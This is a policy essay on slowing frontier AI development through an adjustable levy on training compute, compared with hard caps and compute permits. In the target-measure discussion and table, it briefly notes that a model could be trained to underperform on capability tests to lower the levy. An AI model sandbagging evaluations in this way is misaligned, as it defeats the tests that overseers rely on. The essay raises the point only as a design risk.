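Testing appears to have fallen behind AI development. OpenAI released five models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, in the seven months to July 2026. METR has limited staff and needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation. In mid-2026 it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the models it had not measured. In May it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks arrived in November, and by then the frontier horizon had probably tripled.

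To see what a figure would require, suppose that safeguards built for one model remain adequate until capability rises by 5 ECI points, which Epoch AI once found roughly equal to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Suppose also that methods improve threefold a year, and that 15-fold growth in effective compute always raises capability by 14 points, as it did recently. The permitted growth in training compute then depends on how long it takes to renew the tests and safeguards.

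| Time to renew tests and safeguards | Allowed ECI growth per year | Growth in effective compute | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15 points | 18× | 6.1× |
| 6 months | 10 points | 6.9× | 2.3× |
| 9 months | 6.7 points | 3.6× | 1.2× |
| 12 months | 5 points | 2.6× | 0.9× |

If the number in the first column is four months, today's growth is acceptable and no levy is necessary. If it is a year, companies have to train with less compute each year than the year before. The policy debate is about the range between these two values, and nobody has measured the number for safeguards, as opposed to tests.

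Three kinds of evidence would help. Testers could record how long each round takes, from getting access to a model to having a working defence against its new abilities. They could also try old safeguards on new models and record the capability at which the safeguards fail, to replace the assumed 5 points. The link between compute and capability also needs regular checking, because the figure of 14 points a year comes from the reasoning era. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, a limit of 10 would not have restrained anyone.

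Even with more evidence, this rationale would be incomplete, because the time in the first column depends on money. A larger METR might have replaced its tasks in two months, so instead of slowing development, a government could spend more on testing, which a levy could fund. People who expect no safeguard to work on a system much more capable than its makers will reject any positive growth rate, however quick the testing.

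### The candidates compared

Training compute is the most practical measure for setting the rate, since companies know how much they use, auditors can check it, and companies use less of it when it costs more. But it should not be the only measure. A government could adjust the levy each year to bring the growth of compute to its target, and use capability tests every year or two, including tests of unreleased models, to decide whether that target was still low enough. Errors in any one capability score would then matter less, and a company that trained a model to do badly on the tests would get a lower levy only after a delay.

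| Target measure | Outsiders can observe it | Moves before the harm | Responds to the levy | Tracks the risk | Costly to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | Yes, if companies must report; poorly otherwise | Yes | Yes | Loosely, and less as methods improve | Partly; work can move to stages that do not count |
| Total R&D compute | The total, but not the share used for research | Yes | Yes | Somewhat better, because it includes experiments | Partly; companies can relabel research as customer use |
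| Capability indices | Yes for public models | Yes, but only once a model exists | Slowly | Better than compute | No; companies can underperform or withhold models |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Only with access to the model | Yes, perhaps by months | Slowly and in jumps | Best | No; companies gain from a failed test |
| Serious incidents | Partly; companies report their own | No | Hardly | Only for frequent, smaller harms | No; companies can leave incidents out |

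## A levy on the growth of frontier training compute, worked through

Suppose a government decides that the computing power used in frontier training should no more than double each year, instead of growing four- or fivefold. It charges companies for training compute and raises the charge until growth slows to that rate. This levy is invented, and its numbers only illustrate how such a rule would behave.

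*AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) proposes the closest published design, a national sales tax on AI use. An independent labour-market body would tie the tax rate to real wages or to unemployment caused by AI, rather than to compute growth, and the tax could become a subsidy. In their model, a fixed tax does a lot of damage if it is based on a wrong guess about whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. Of the policies they compared, only the adjustable tax helped in both cases.

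### Who pays, and on what

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Who pays | The company that develops the model, whether it owns or rents the chips |
| Tax base | All the company's training compute in a year, worldwide, above an allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who reports | Every company that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP a year for training, with confirmation from its cloud provider |
| Target measure | The total of all reported training compute |
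| Target | Twice the previous year's total |
| Rate | A percentage of a reference price of $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Reset | Once a year, with the change spread over 12 months |

The allowance exempts universities and small companies from the levy, and a company that passes it pays only on the excess. Splitting a large run into several small ones doesn't reduce the levy, because the tax base includes all of a company's runs. Companies start reporting well before they start paying, so the reported total doesn't jump when a new company passes the allowance.

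Google trains on its own chips and isn't billed for them, so the levy needs a reference price. At $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the round figure from the earlier damage calculation, a run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) costs $500 million. If that is the company's only run of the year, a levy of 100 per cent adds $400 million.

A government could tax the chips instead. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish taxes on owning computing hardware, which are taxes on capital, from taxes on the services it produces. They would tax tokens when a consumer buys them, and they advise exempting AI development from compute taxes. This levy taxes that development. The approaches differ because Korinek and Lockwood want to raise revenue in an economy where wages shrink, and they leave aside taxes meant to correct a harm.

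Chips are easier to count than operations. But under a tax on chips, a hospital would pay as much per chip as an AI company, and a company that has already paid for the year has an incentive to run its chips day and night. Faivre and Cen make a similar distinction for electricity, where a tax on use encourages a data centre to use less, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages it to keep its demand steady. A charge on operations also discourages training on chips that a company already owns, so it works sooner. This matters for a rule where each change depends on the observed result of the last.

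The drawback is that someone has to separate training compute from all other compute. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Gan also cites research finding that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules on large training runs. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

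### Why the rate has to keep rising

Let G be the factor by which frontier training compute would grow each year without a levy. The levy, T, is a fraction of the compute price, so companies pay 1 + T times that price. If e is the price elasticity and Q₀ is the compute used in the year before the levy starts, compute after t years is

Q = Q₀ × Gᵗ ÷ (1 + T)ᵉ

Dividing this by the previous year's figure gives the growth factor:

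growth = G ÷ [(1 + T this year) ÷ (1 + T last year)]ᵉ

If T stays the same, the bracket equals one and compute grows by G, as it would without a levy. Suppose that e is 1 and G is 4, as in Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months. A permanent levy of 100 per cent then halves the amount of compute. Growth makes up for the halving in six months, so companies reach every later level of compute six months late, and the delay does not grow.

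To hold growth at a target factor g*, the government has to raise the price every year:

1 + T this year = (1 + T last year) × (G ÷ g*)^(1/e)

The table shows the levy that limits compute to doubling when it would otherwise quadruple. The last column compares companies' total spending on compute and the levy with what they would have spent on compute if there were no levy.

| Elasticity, e | Levy in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Spending in year 3, compared with no levy |
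|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 100% | 183% | 0.35 times |
| 1 | 100% | 300% | 700% | The same |
| 0.5 | 300% | 1,500% | 6,300% | 8 times |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and the elasticity is 1, the price would have to increase by a factor of 2.5 each year instead of doubling.

The bottom row's elasticity of 0.5 is plausible for the first small price increases but not for the large ones. Spending without a levy would be 64 times its starting level by the third year, and companies could not raise eight times that amount. A company with a fixed budget buys half as much when the price doubles, which is an elasticity of 1.

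With an elasticity of 1, the levy reaches the earlier example's middle estimate of the damage, $15 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, in the fourth year and passes the highest estimate, $8 billion, in the 13th. The government can start without choosing between those estimates, but each increase implies a higher value for the damage, as Britain's target does for carbon. Eventually someone will ask whether holding growth to a doubling is worth that much.

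The result also depends on where the money for training comes from. Tom Holden, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), points out that taxes on capital now affect only the level of output, but would lower its growth rate if capital were essentially the only input. Korinek and Lockwood model such an economy, in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest what they don't spend on their own goals. At the 20 per cent return they use as an example, a steady 10 per cent tax on capital and its returns would cut growth from 20 to 8 per cent a year.

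A constant levy could also slow the growth of training compute permanently if a company's training budget is always a fixed multiple of what last year's models earned, and those earnings are proportional to compute. A levy of 100 per cent would then halve the compute that each year's earnings can buy, so growth would fall from fourfold to twofold a year and stay there. AI companies rely on both investors and customers, so the levy needed to keep growth at twofold is probably somewhere between a constant rate and one that doubles the price each year. This uncertainty is a good reason to adjust the rate to observed growth rather than fix a schedule in advance.

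### Growth targets and path targets

The obvious rule compares each year's growth with the target:

new (1 + T) = old (1 + T) × (actual growth ÷ g*)ᵏ

Here k is the strength of the adjustment. If k is 0.5 and compute quadruples instead of doubling, the price rises by a factor of √2, so the first levy is 41 per cent.

This rule never reaches its target. Growth settles where the yearly price increase that it triggers is just enough to sustain it. Taking logarithms,

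ln(growth ÷ g*) = ln(G ÷ g*) ÷ (1 + ke)

With k at 0.5 and e at 1, compute ends up growing about 3.2-fold a year instead of the targeted twofold. A larger k narrows the gap, but the rule is stable only if ke is below 1, and just under that limit compute still grows about 2.8-fold a year.

The reason is that multiplying the yearly growth factors together gives total growth since the start. Under this rule, 1 + T therefore equals (compute ÷ path)ᵏ, where the path is the compute companies would have used if their use had doubled every year. The levy can keep rising only if compute keeps growing faster than the path.

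The alternative is to let the excess over the path decide how much the price rises:

new (1 + T) = old (1 + T) × (actual compute ÷ path)ᵏ

The next table compares the two rules, again with G at 4, g* at 2, k at 0.5 and e at 1.

| Year | Growth rule: levy | Growth rule: growth | Path rule: levy | Path rule: growth | Path rule: compute ÷ path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4.0 | 0% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
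| 2 | 41% | 2.8 | 41% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 68% | 3.4 | 138% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 118% | 3.1 | 336% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 171% | 3.2 | 735% | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The path rule does bring growth down to twofold, and it is stable as long as ke is below 2. But compute stays above the path, at a distance given by

ln(compute ÷ path) = ln(G ÷ g*) ÷ (ke)

In this example, training compute settles at four times the target path. Since the path doubles every year, companies reach each level of compute two years earlier than the government intended.

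Central bankers face a similar choice between targeting inflation, which leaves past misses uncorrected, and targeting the price level, which requires making up for them. For AI, targeting a path for the level of compute seems better than targeting its growth rate, because any danger from compute presumably depends on how much companies have, and a growth target lets them keep the extra compute from every past overshoot.

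As in Switzerland, a scheduled increase can remove most of the gap. If the law doubles 1 + T every year and the path rule only corrects that schedule, the gap disappears when e is 1. If e is really 0.5, compute settles at four times the path, instead of 16 times without the schedule.

### How companies would respond

Nobody setting the first rate would know the price elasticity of demand for compute with any confidence. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, complains about "those pesky elasticities" but gives no figure. The fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's spending on compute shows how fast demand is rising, but not how it responds to price. At fourfold growth and an elasticity of 1, a levy of 20 per cent would delay a company's compute growth by about seven weeks.

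Shortages could make the first response even smaller. Anthropic's filing also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. Suppose a company wants 150 units of compute for training at today's price but can get only 100. With an elasticity of 1, a levy of up to 50 per cent would only reduce the unmet demand, and the company would train less only if the levy rose above that.

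However, the response is larger because companies can easily switch compute between uses. A levy on training alone makes serving customers more attractive, and a company can move chips from training to serving without selling any. There may be a lot to move, since Gan reports that in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of the movement would be real and some would be relabelling, but the government would see the same fall in reported training either way.

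Gordon and Patel point out that a tax can't both sharply reduce AI use and raise a lot of money, because reducing use shrinks the tax base. This conflict is weaker here because the amount of compute companies would use without the levy is growing so fast. In the example with an elasticity of 1, revenue grows every year even though the levy removes a growing share of that compute. A finance ministry that came to depend on this money would have a reason to want more training, so it should probably not choose the target.

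Companies would also train early to avoid the next increase. If the price doubled every January, a run that used $100 million of compute would cost $200 million in December and $400 million a month later. Spreading the increase over the year, at about 6 per cent a month, would remove the January jump, but companies would still have a reason to train sooner. The shortage of chips would limit this, because a company that is already using all its chips can't bring much training forward.

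Companies can also distort measured growth by training early. Suppose they plan to use one unit of compute in the year before the levy and four in the next. If they use one of those four units a year early, the totals become two and three, and measured growth is 1.5-fold instead of fourfold. A growth rule would then charge nothing. The following year's growth would look faster, but the inflated starting year would permanently lower the levy. The law should therefore measure growth from a year that ended before anyone proposed the levy.

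The small number of companies is a more basic difficulty. The least-cost theorem assumes that each payer takes the charge as given, but each of five AI companies could noticeably change next year's rate. Vossler and colleagues give a formula for the long-run charge when N identical firms all take this into account. It is lower than the ordinary charge by

k × S ÷ (N × r)

where k is the adjustment per unit of excess, S is the standard and r is the interest rate at which firms discount the future. In the earlier pollution example, the standard is 60 and the ordinary charge is $20. With k at 0.25 and r at 10 per cent, the reduction is $150 ÷ N. A hundred firms would pay $18.50 and ten would pay $5. Five firms would pay nothing, because the prospect of a charge would be enough to keep them at the standard.

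The levy meets the standard in every case, even when companies look ahead to next year's rate. But looking ahead makes the cuts more expensive than necessary when companies differ in size. A company with more training compute saves more from a lower rate next year, so it will give up training that is worth more than the training a smaller company goes ahead with. Adjusting the rate more slowly reduces this effect, but the target then takes longer to reach.

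### When dearer compute makes developers more careful

A higher price might lead companies to cut safety work along with everything else. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a contest in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts them all. For each developer,

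performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

and the chance that it causes no disaster is safety ÷ (1 + safety). The number θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Using less compute therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies when identical developers compete, so more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely when θ is above α ÷ β and more likely when θ is below it. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of parameter values but did not prove it.

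Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is a θ of 1, and a developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If the price leads it to halve both kinds of compute, that chance rises to 92.7 per cent when θ is 2 but falls to 88.3 per cent when θ is 0.5. We don't yet know which case describes AI. In a 2022 study by Bai and others, the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models scaled similarly with size. Jensen and colleagues take this as a hint that cheaper compute might sometimes improve safety.

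Their price applies to all compute, but the levy in this example applies only to training. If a developer trains less and keeps its safety compute unchanged, safety improves for any positive θ. This is a strong argument for leaving safety research untaxed, though companies would then have a reason to label other work as safety research.

Gan's results also suggest that the risk of catastrophe depends on where the compute goes. In the baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start of the takeoff period, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. A levy that only moved compute from training to customers would not produce that reduction.

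The contest model also applies to exemptions, because exempting one company from a levy works like subsidising it. If the prize for winning does not grow with performance, a very large subsidy for one developer makes disaster unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. But unless θ is low, a modest subsidy makes disaster more likely. A small concession to a national favourite could therefore be worse than charging everyone or no one.

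### Capital, growth and competitiveness

The news site PYMNTS reported that compute taxes became a popular idea in 2026, mostly as an answer to job losses. Most objections are therefore to broad taxes that would pay for benefits or slow automation.

Albrecht calls a compute tax "about as bad as a tax can be". He relies on a theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should not tax goods companies use to make other goods. Compute goes into drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so taxing it raises the cost of all of them. Data centres are also capital, and he argues that a tax on capital ends up lowering wages. Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026) is a reply by a blogger who had written that a tax on GPUs might become necessary. It accepts that the tax would be costly, but objects that Albrecht is looking for the best tax in normal times,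 while the blogger was asking what to do if other taxes were already at their limit and government debt threatened to spiral.

A similar reply applies to catastrophic risk. The theorem is about raising revenue when production doesn't harm outsiders, and Albrecht concedes that a compute tax might suit someone who simply wants less AI. Korinek and Lockwood also allow for taxes that steer technology. They cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which taxing robots can be worthwhile because it encourages companies to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them.

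Albrecht's better argument rests on Pigou's own principle. Training may benefit outsiders, because other companies learn from it and build on the results. If those benefits outweigh the harm, the right policy is a subsidy. The levy's arithmetic doesn't show which is larger, so someone who supports the levy has to believe that the danger from faster training outweighs the benefits lost by slowing it.

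He also doubts that anyone can define taxable compute without either leaving a loophole or taxing every laptop. The allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP exempts laptops, but loopholes are a serious problem that gets worse as the rate rises.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that cutting AI use across the board would hurt productivity, medical research and American competitiveness. It quotes a Brookings comparison of a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag 2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, also predicts slower productivity growth, along with more investment abroad.

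A levy on frontier training leaves existing models as cheap as before, so a hospital could keep using them and finding new uses for them. But the hospital would get the next model later, and that delay is the levy's main drawback. The delay would do the most harm if AI is about to speed up medical research, which is also when many people would expect the danger to be greatest.

### How much time a levy buys

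Zvi Mowshowitz's *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, considers a tax on each request to an AI model. Because compute keeps getting cheaper, he thinks such a tax would at best gain a little time unless it made up most of the cost of using a model. It could also do harm, since a fixed charge favours the most powerful models, which get more done per request. He would rather tax training runs, at a rate that rises with their size, because they are more dangerous and easier to find.

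As compute gets cheaper, a levy set as a fixed percentage weakens, while a fixed dollar charge makes up more of the total price. Suppose that compute gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, that this accounts for part of the fourfold growth, and that e is 1. Without the price fall, compute would grow 2.8-fold. A constant charge per FLOP would eventually make up nearly the whole price, so cheaper chips would hardly lower it and growth would approach 2.8-fold. The charge would still have to rise to bring growth down to twofold.

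Gan's model gives a rough idea of the time gained. Research speed in the model depends on the square root of compute and on how good the current AI is at research. The takeoff period ends when the accumulated square root of compute reaches a fixed total, which takes 18 months if compute doubles every six months. If a levy made compute double every 12 months instead, starting on the first day of the period, the period would last about 22½ months. If the levy had started two years earlier, companies would enter the period with a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had, and it would last 36 months.

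Mowshowitz's doubt therefore applies to a levy that starts late. Four and a half months is a small gain from doubling the price of compute every year, but 18 months would be a long time for safety research. To gain 18 months, the government would have to start the levy while the danger was still remote and the case for acting looked weakest.

### Training abroad

Albrecht expects an American compute tax to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else electricity and taxes are low. The levy in this example is charged by company instead of by data center location, so an American company would pay for a run in Abu Dhabi as it would for one in Texas. A foreign company could pay as a condition of selling its model in the United States. Mowshowitz suggests a similar check, in which officials who find a model in use can ask whether anyone paid the tax on its training. This check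 would miss a model that a company used only internally.

Following the company requires knowing who uses each data centre, which the US government already expects the industry to find out. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries.

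The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, a fifth of the allowance in this example. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so spreading a run across several sites does not avoid the limit. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips.

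An earlier BIS rule, from January 2026, required applicants for certain licences to list remote users in China and several other countries, and required recipients of the chips to screen their customers. A tax authority could use such records to link computing power to the companies using it. The records would not show whether a customer was training a model or running one, so the authority would also need the cloud providers' logs.

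The November rule had been in force for less than three weeks by early December, so it is weaker evidence than a rule that has been shown to work. Quartz (2026) describes an earlier dispute over whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. BIS replied that the requirement had existed since 2023. If companies could miss or ignore a licence requirement for chips, which have to be physically shipped, a levy on operations would be at least as hard to enforce abroad.

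Leakage would also distort how the levy adjusts. If companies moved a third of their training abroad, where officials could not observe it, a tripling of compute would be measured as the intended doubling, and the levy would stop rising. If officials could count the foreign runs but not charge for them, the rate would keep rising for the companies that stayed.

Competition from developers outside the levy is harder to deal with than evasion. Suppose foreign companies' training compute also quadruples every year but is six months behind, so they have half as much as American companies. If the levy holds American compute to a doubling each year, foreign companies catch up after one year and have twice as much after two. The United States could slow them with export controls on chips, or agree with other governments to charge the same levy. Without either measure, American companies would soon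 lose their lead, even under a growth target that seems moderate at home.

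## Taxing research compute below a hard cap, and tradable compute permits

A government that sets a levy by trial and error finds the right rate by adjusting it each time companies miss the target. This works for smoke or traffic because the government can correct a miss the following year. The most serious objection to using the method for advanced AI is that a miss could lead to a catastrophe, after which there may be nobody left to correct the rate.

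### Missing the target and causing the harm

Suppose that every year in which companies exceed the compute target carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in which everything is lost. If the government needs five years to find the right tax rate, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. If it needs 20 years, the chance falls to 0.82. Even the five-year risk, about one in 20, is far too high to accept for the sake of finding a tax rate.

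This calculation assumes that the danger begins at the target. If the target is missed, companies have trained with more compute than the government wanted, which a higher rate can correct. The irreversible harm comes from what a model does. The objection therefore matters less the further the government sets its target below the dangerous level.

In the earlier example of a levy adjusted to a target path, companies used 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8 times the target in the first five years. Suppose safeguards improve fast enough for the dangerous level of compute to double each year, as the target does. If that level is five times the target, companies exceed the target every year but never reach the dangerous level. If it is three times the target, they pass it in the third year and stay above it, because the levy lets compute settle at four times the target.

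A wide margin is therefore a good answer to the objection, but when the target doubles every year, setting it at a fifth of the dangerous level delays each amount of compute by a little over two years. The government also has to know roughly where the danger begins. Baumol and Oates were thinking of harms such as dirty rivers, where setting a standard slightly wrong is a small mistake.

### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

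Under a hard cap, the government chooses the amount of compute directly, so it doesn't need to find a tax rate. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman 1974) works out when a fixed quantity is better than a fixed price, such as a tax. If the government knew all the costs and damages, either would give the same result. If it is unsure what cuts will cost, it can't predict how much a tax will reduce compute. A cap fixes the amount but leaves the cost of the cut uncertain.

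Let s be the variance of the government's error about the marginal cost of cuts. Let c be the slope of that marginal cost, and b the slope of the marginal damage. When both are straight lines,

advantage of a price over a quantity = s(c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Suppose the government expects the best cut in compute to be 50 units. It expects the last unit cut to cost companies $100 and to avoid $100 of damage. Each further unit costs $2 more to cut than the one before, so c is 2. Actual costs are either $10 higher or $10 lower than expected, with equal probability, so s is 100.

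If costs are $10 higher, a cap still produces a cut of 50. Under a $100 charge, companies stop at 45 because cutting another unit would cost them more than paying the charge. The five-unit shortfall matters more if damage rises steeply.

| | b = 1 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost that companies save by cutting 5 fewer units | $525 | $525 |
| Extra damage | $512.50 | $575 |
| Advantage of the charge | +$12.50 | −$50 |

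The result is the same if costs are $10 lower and companies cut five units too many. A charge is better when damage rises gently, since it lets companies avoid cuts that cost more than they are worth. When damage rises steeply, even a small shortfall in cuts does a lot of harm, so a cap is better.

Uncertainty about the damage itself doesn't appear in the formula because it affects both policies equally. But Weitzman adds that a cap does better relative to a charge if costs and damages tend to be high at the same time, because a charge then lets companies cut less just when cuts are worth most. This could well be true of AI, since giving up compute would cost companies most when much better models were within reach, which may also be when the danger was greatest.

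The formula also requires estimates of probabilities and slopes. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, compares taxes and caps without them, ranking each policy by its worst expected result. By this standard, the best cap is at least as good as the best tax if economists know only a range of possible cost curves, and strictly better if they know nothing specific about the slope of marginal cost. That describes what they know about the demand for training compute fairly well. But a government willing to assign rough probabilities need not judge policies by their worst case. Hill's model also assumes that the government sets the tax only once.

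Adjusting the charge narrows the difference between it and the cap. Weitzman says his comparison becomes irrelevant if a government can adjust continually and companies respond at once. Yearly adjustments have part of this effect. In the example with b at 6 and costs $10 higher than expected, suppose the government halves the five-unit shortfall each year. The charge is $50 worse than the cap in the first year, equal to it in the second and $6.25 better in the third. It overtakes the cap because the best cut at the higher costs is 48.75 units, which the charge reaches in the third year, while the cap still requires 50.

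Nearly all the loss comes in the first year, so the adjustable charge looks good if everyone survives that year.

### A sudden threshold

If damage jumps at some level of compute, b is very large there and the formula strongly favours a cap. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply planes is wasteful because some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price might produce too few planes.

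William Pizer, who later studied adjustable carbon taxes with Harris, tested this reasoning on climate change in *Climate Change Catastrophes* (2003). He simulated a world in which warming does little damage below 3°C and wrecks the economy above 4°C. The best cap on emissions was worth about $600 billion more than the best tax. But each was worth more than $34 trillion compared with doing nothing, so choosing the right instrument added less than 2 per cent. With other damage curves, the cap was never more than 10 per cent better than the tax.

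One reason is that a strict enough tax also prevents the catastrophe, and preventing it accounts for almost all the benefit. The other is that a cap on emissions doesn't guarantee a particular temperature. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a tonne of emissions causes, so the cap, like the tax, has to be stricter than will usually turn out to be necessary. Pizer also shows that if nobody knows where the threshold is, expected damage rises gradually instead of jumping, which further weakens the case for a cap.

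Both points apply to AI. Limiting compute does not set a fixed limit on what a model can do, because methods keep improving. Nobody has located a threshold either. But Pizer's result gives less support to a levy that starts low and rises by trial, because his tax is optimal from the start. It rises from $35 a tonne of carbon to more than $500 over 50 years.

The legal scholar Weisbach concludes that carbon taxes and permit systems can work in much the same way if lawmakers design them flexibly, even when there are tipping points. He adds that flexibility is harder to keep when several countries have to coordinate, because changing either the tax rate or the number of permits may be difficult. An international agreement on AI would have this problem too.

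### A cap with a tax below it

A government can also combine a tax with a hard cap. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (2026) proposes restrictions on the compute that AI companies use for research and development. Calero is not sure that slowing AI will ever be desirable, but wants the means to be ready.

| Layer | What it applies to | Calero's reason |
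|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Each company's total R&D compute in a year | Some dangers, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals or helps with mass killing, may appear suddenly |
| Progressive tax | R&D compute just below the cap | Other harms grow gradually, and society needs time to adapt to them |
| Training limit | The compute in any single training run | A company could otherwise put its whole allowance into one enormous run |
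| Higher cap | Companies with an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress | Safety research would earn a company more compute |

R&D compute is the main target because most improvements in methods come from experiments. Calero estimates that R&D uses about ten times as much compute as the final training run, though this figure is based mainly on an estimate for one company in one year. The training limit takes effect sooner, because slower research takes time to result in weaker models.

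Suppose the cap is 100 units of compute a year. The first 50 units are untaxed, and the tax rate then rises by 4 percentage points with each further unit, reaching 200 per cent at the cap. A company that uses 80 units pays 120 per cent on the last unit but 22.5 per cent on average. If an extra unit is worth 1.6 times its untaxed price to the company, it stops at 65 units. If better methods raise that value to 2.2 times the price, it uses 80. Once the value passes three times the price, only the cap limits its use.

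Calero argues that this lets companies do more of the research they value most, which relieves some of the pressure against the limit, but also means that the tax restrains them less as AI becomes more valuable.

Calero thinks a tax alone would be a poor way to enforce a known limit. To prevent training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a government would have to guess a tax rate that makes them unprofitable. If the rate is too low, it may have little effect, and if it is too high, the tax loses its advantages over a ban. The previous section's example supports this, since the levy needed by the third year ranged from 183 to 6,300 per cent, depending on the elasticity. With a cap, by contrast, the government knows how much compute companies will use but not what the limit will cost them, and Calero warns that too tight a cap could devastate the industry.

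Weitzman later made a theoretical case for such combinations in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (Weitzman, 1978). He found that the best rule for a firm with uncertain costs is a price plus a penalty that grows with the distance from a target. If the uncertainties are independent, the charge per unit should rise as steeply as the marginal damage. In the example with b at 6, the charge is $100 when the company cuts 50 units and rises by $6 for each unit it falls short. If costs are $10 higher, the company cuts 48.75 units, which is the best amount, and it does so in the first year.

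This is a strong argument for a tax that rises with compute instead of a flat one, but it does not determine how steep the tax should be, because nobody knows b for AI.

Weitzman also doubted that regulators could keep adjusting a rule until it was right. Firms don't take a rule seriously if they expect it to change soon, and they learn their true costs only by making the kind of irreversible investment that worried Bohm and Russell.

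Combining a tax with a hard cap deals with the irreversibility objection better than a tax alone. A government can set the tax by trial and error while the cap limits the consequences of any mistake, provided that the cap is below the level of compute that would be dangerous. Calero would let the cap rise over time at a pace the government can change. Because officials may be slow to act, the law could also include automatic triggers, or a schedule of restrictions that applies unless someone overrides it.

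### The overhang

Any limit on AI development creates what Calero calls an overhang, the extra capability that companies could reach as soon as the limit ended. During a pause in large training runs, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, companies can train a much more capable model than the last one, and for a while progress is faster than it would have been without the pause.

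This is Calero's main argument against short pauses. Preparation does most good in a "critical window", when AI is close enough to a dangerous ability for researchers to study that ability but does not yet have it. A six-month pause long before the window only changes when AI enters it. If the rebound comes during the window, people have less time to prepare in it than they would have had without the pause. A slowdown helps if it lasts until AI has passed through the window and people use the extra time to prepare. Otherwise it could do harm, because thieves would have longer to steal a powerful model.

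The overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. Suppose a government forbids any model above a certain capability, and the cheapest such model costs $1 billion to train. If methods improve threefold a year and compute gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, as in earlier examples, the same model costs about $13 million three years later. Far more organisations could then afford to break the law. Capping R&D compute would slow improvements in methods but not in chips.

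An adjustable levy also creates an overhang. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1, the levy reaches 700 per cent in the third year, and companies use an eighth of the compute they otherwise would. If Congress then repealed the levy, they would immediately want eight times as much. A legislature that might change its mind should therefore plan how to lower the levy gradually.

The overhang may be smaller than these calculations suggest. Calero points out that chip makers improve partly through experience and large orders, so a five-year cap would slow their progress by reducing demand. Companies are also already short of chips, which limits how quickly they could rebound once it ended.

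### Doubts about enforcement

Calero admits that R&D compute is harder to police than training runs, because it is spread over many experiments. A company could relabel research as customer use, and an inspector who subtracts customer use from total compute would be relying on the same labels. The limit on single runs gives some protection, since a huge training run is hard to disguise. Calero would count all compute that a company controls and that benefits its research, including failed runs.

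A company could also split itself into several firms, each with its own cap, so the law would have to count related firms as one. A cap for each company restrains only the leaders, so their rivals could catch up, partly by using published research, until many companies were at the limit. That is an improvement for someone who worries mainly about one company gaining too much power, but it could be worse for someone who worries about a race.

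Calero prefers gradual restrictions but accepts that a complete pause could be right if harm rises suddenly with capability and gives no early warning, or if preparation would take more time than any slowdown could provide. Adjusting a levy by trial would also be most dangerous in these circumstances.

### Permits weighted by risk

Calero considers a market in compute permits but doubts that it suits AI, because a FLOP may be more dangerous in a frontier laboratory than in a start-up. A tonne of carbon, by contrast, does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

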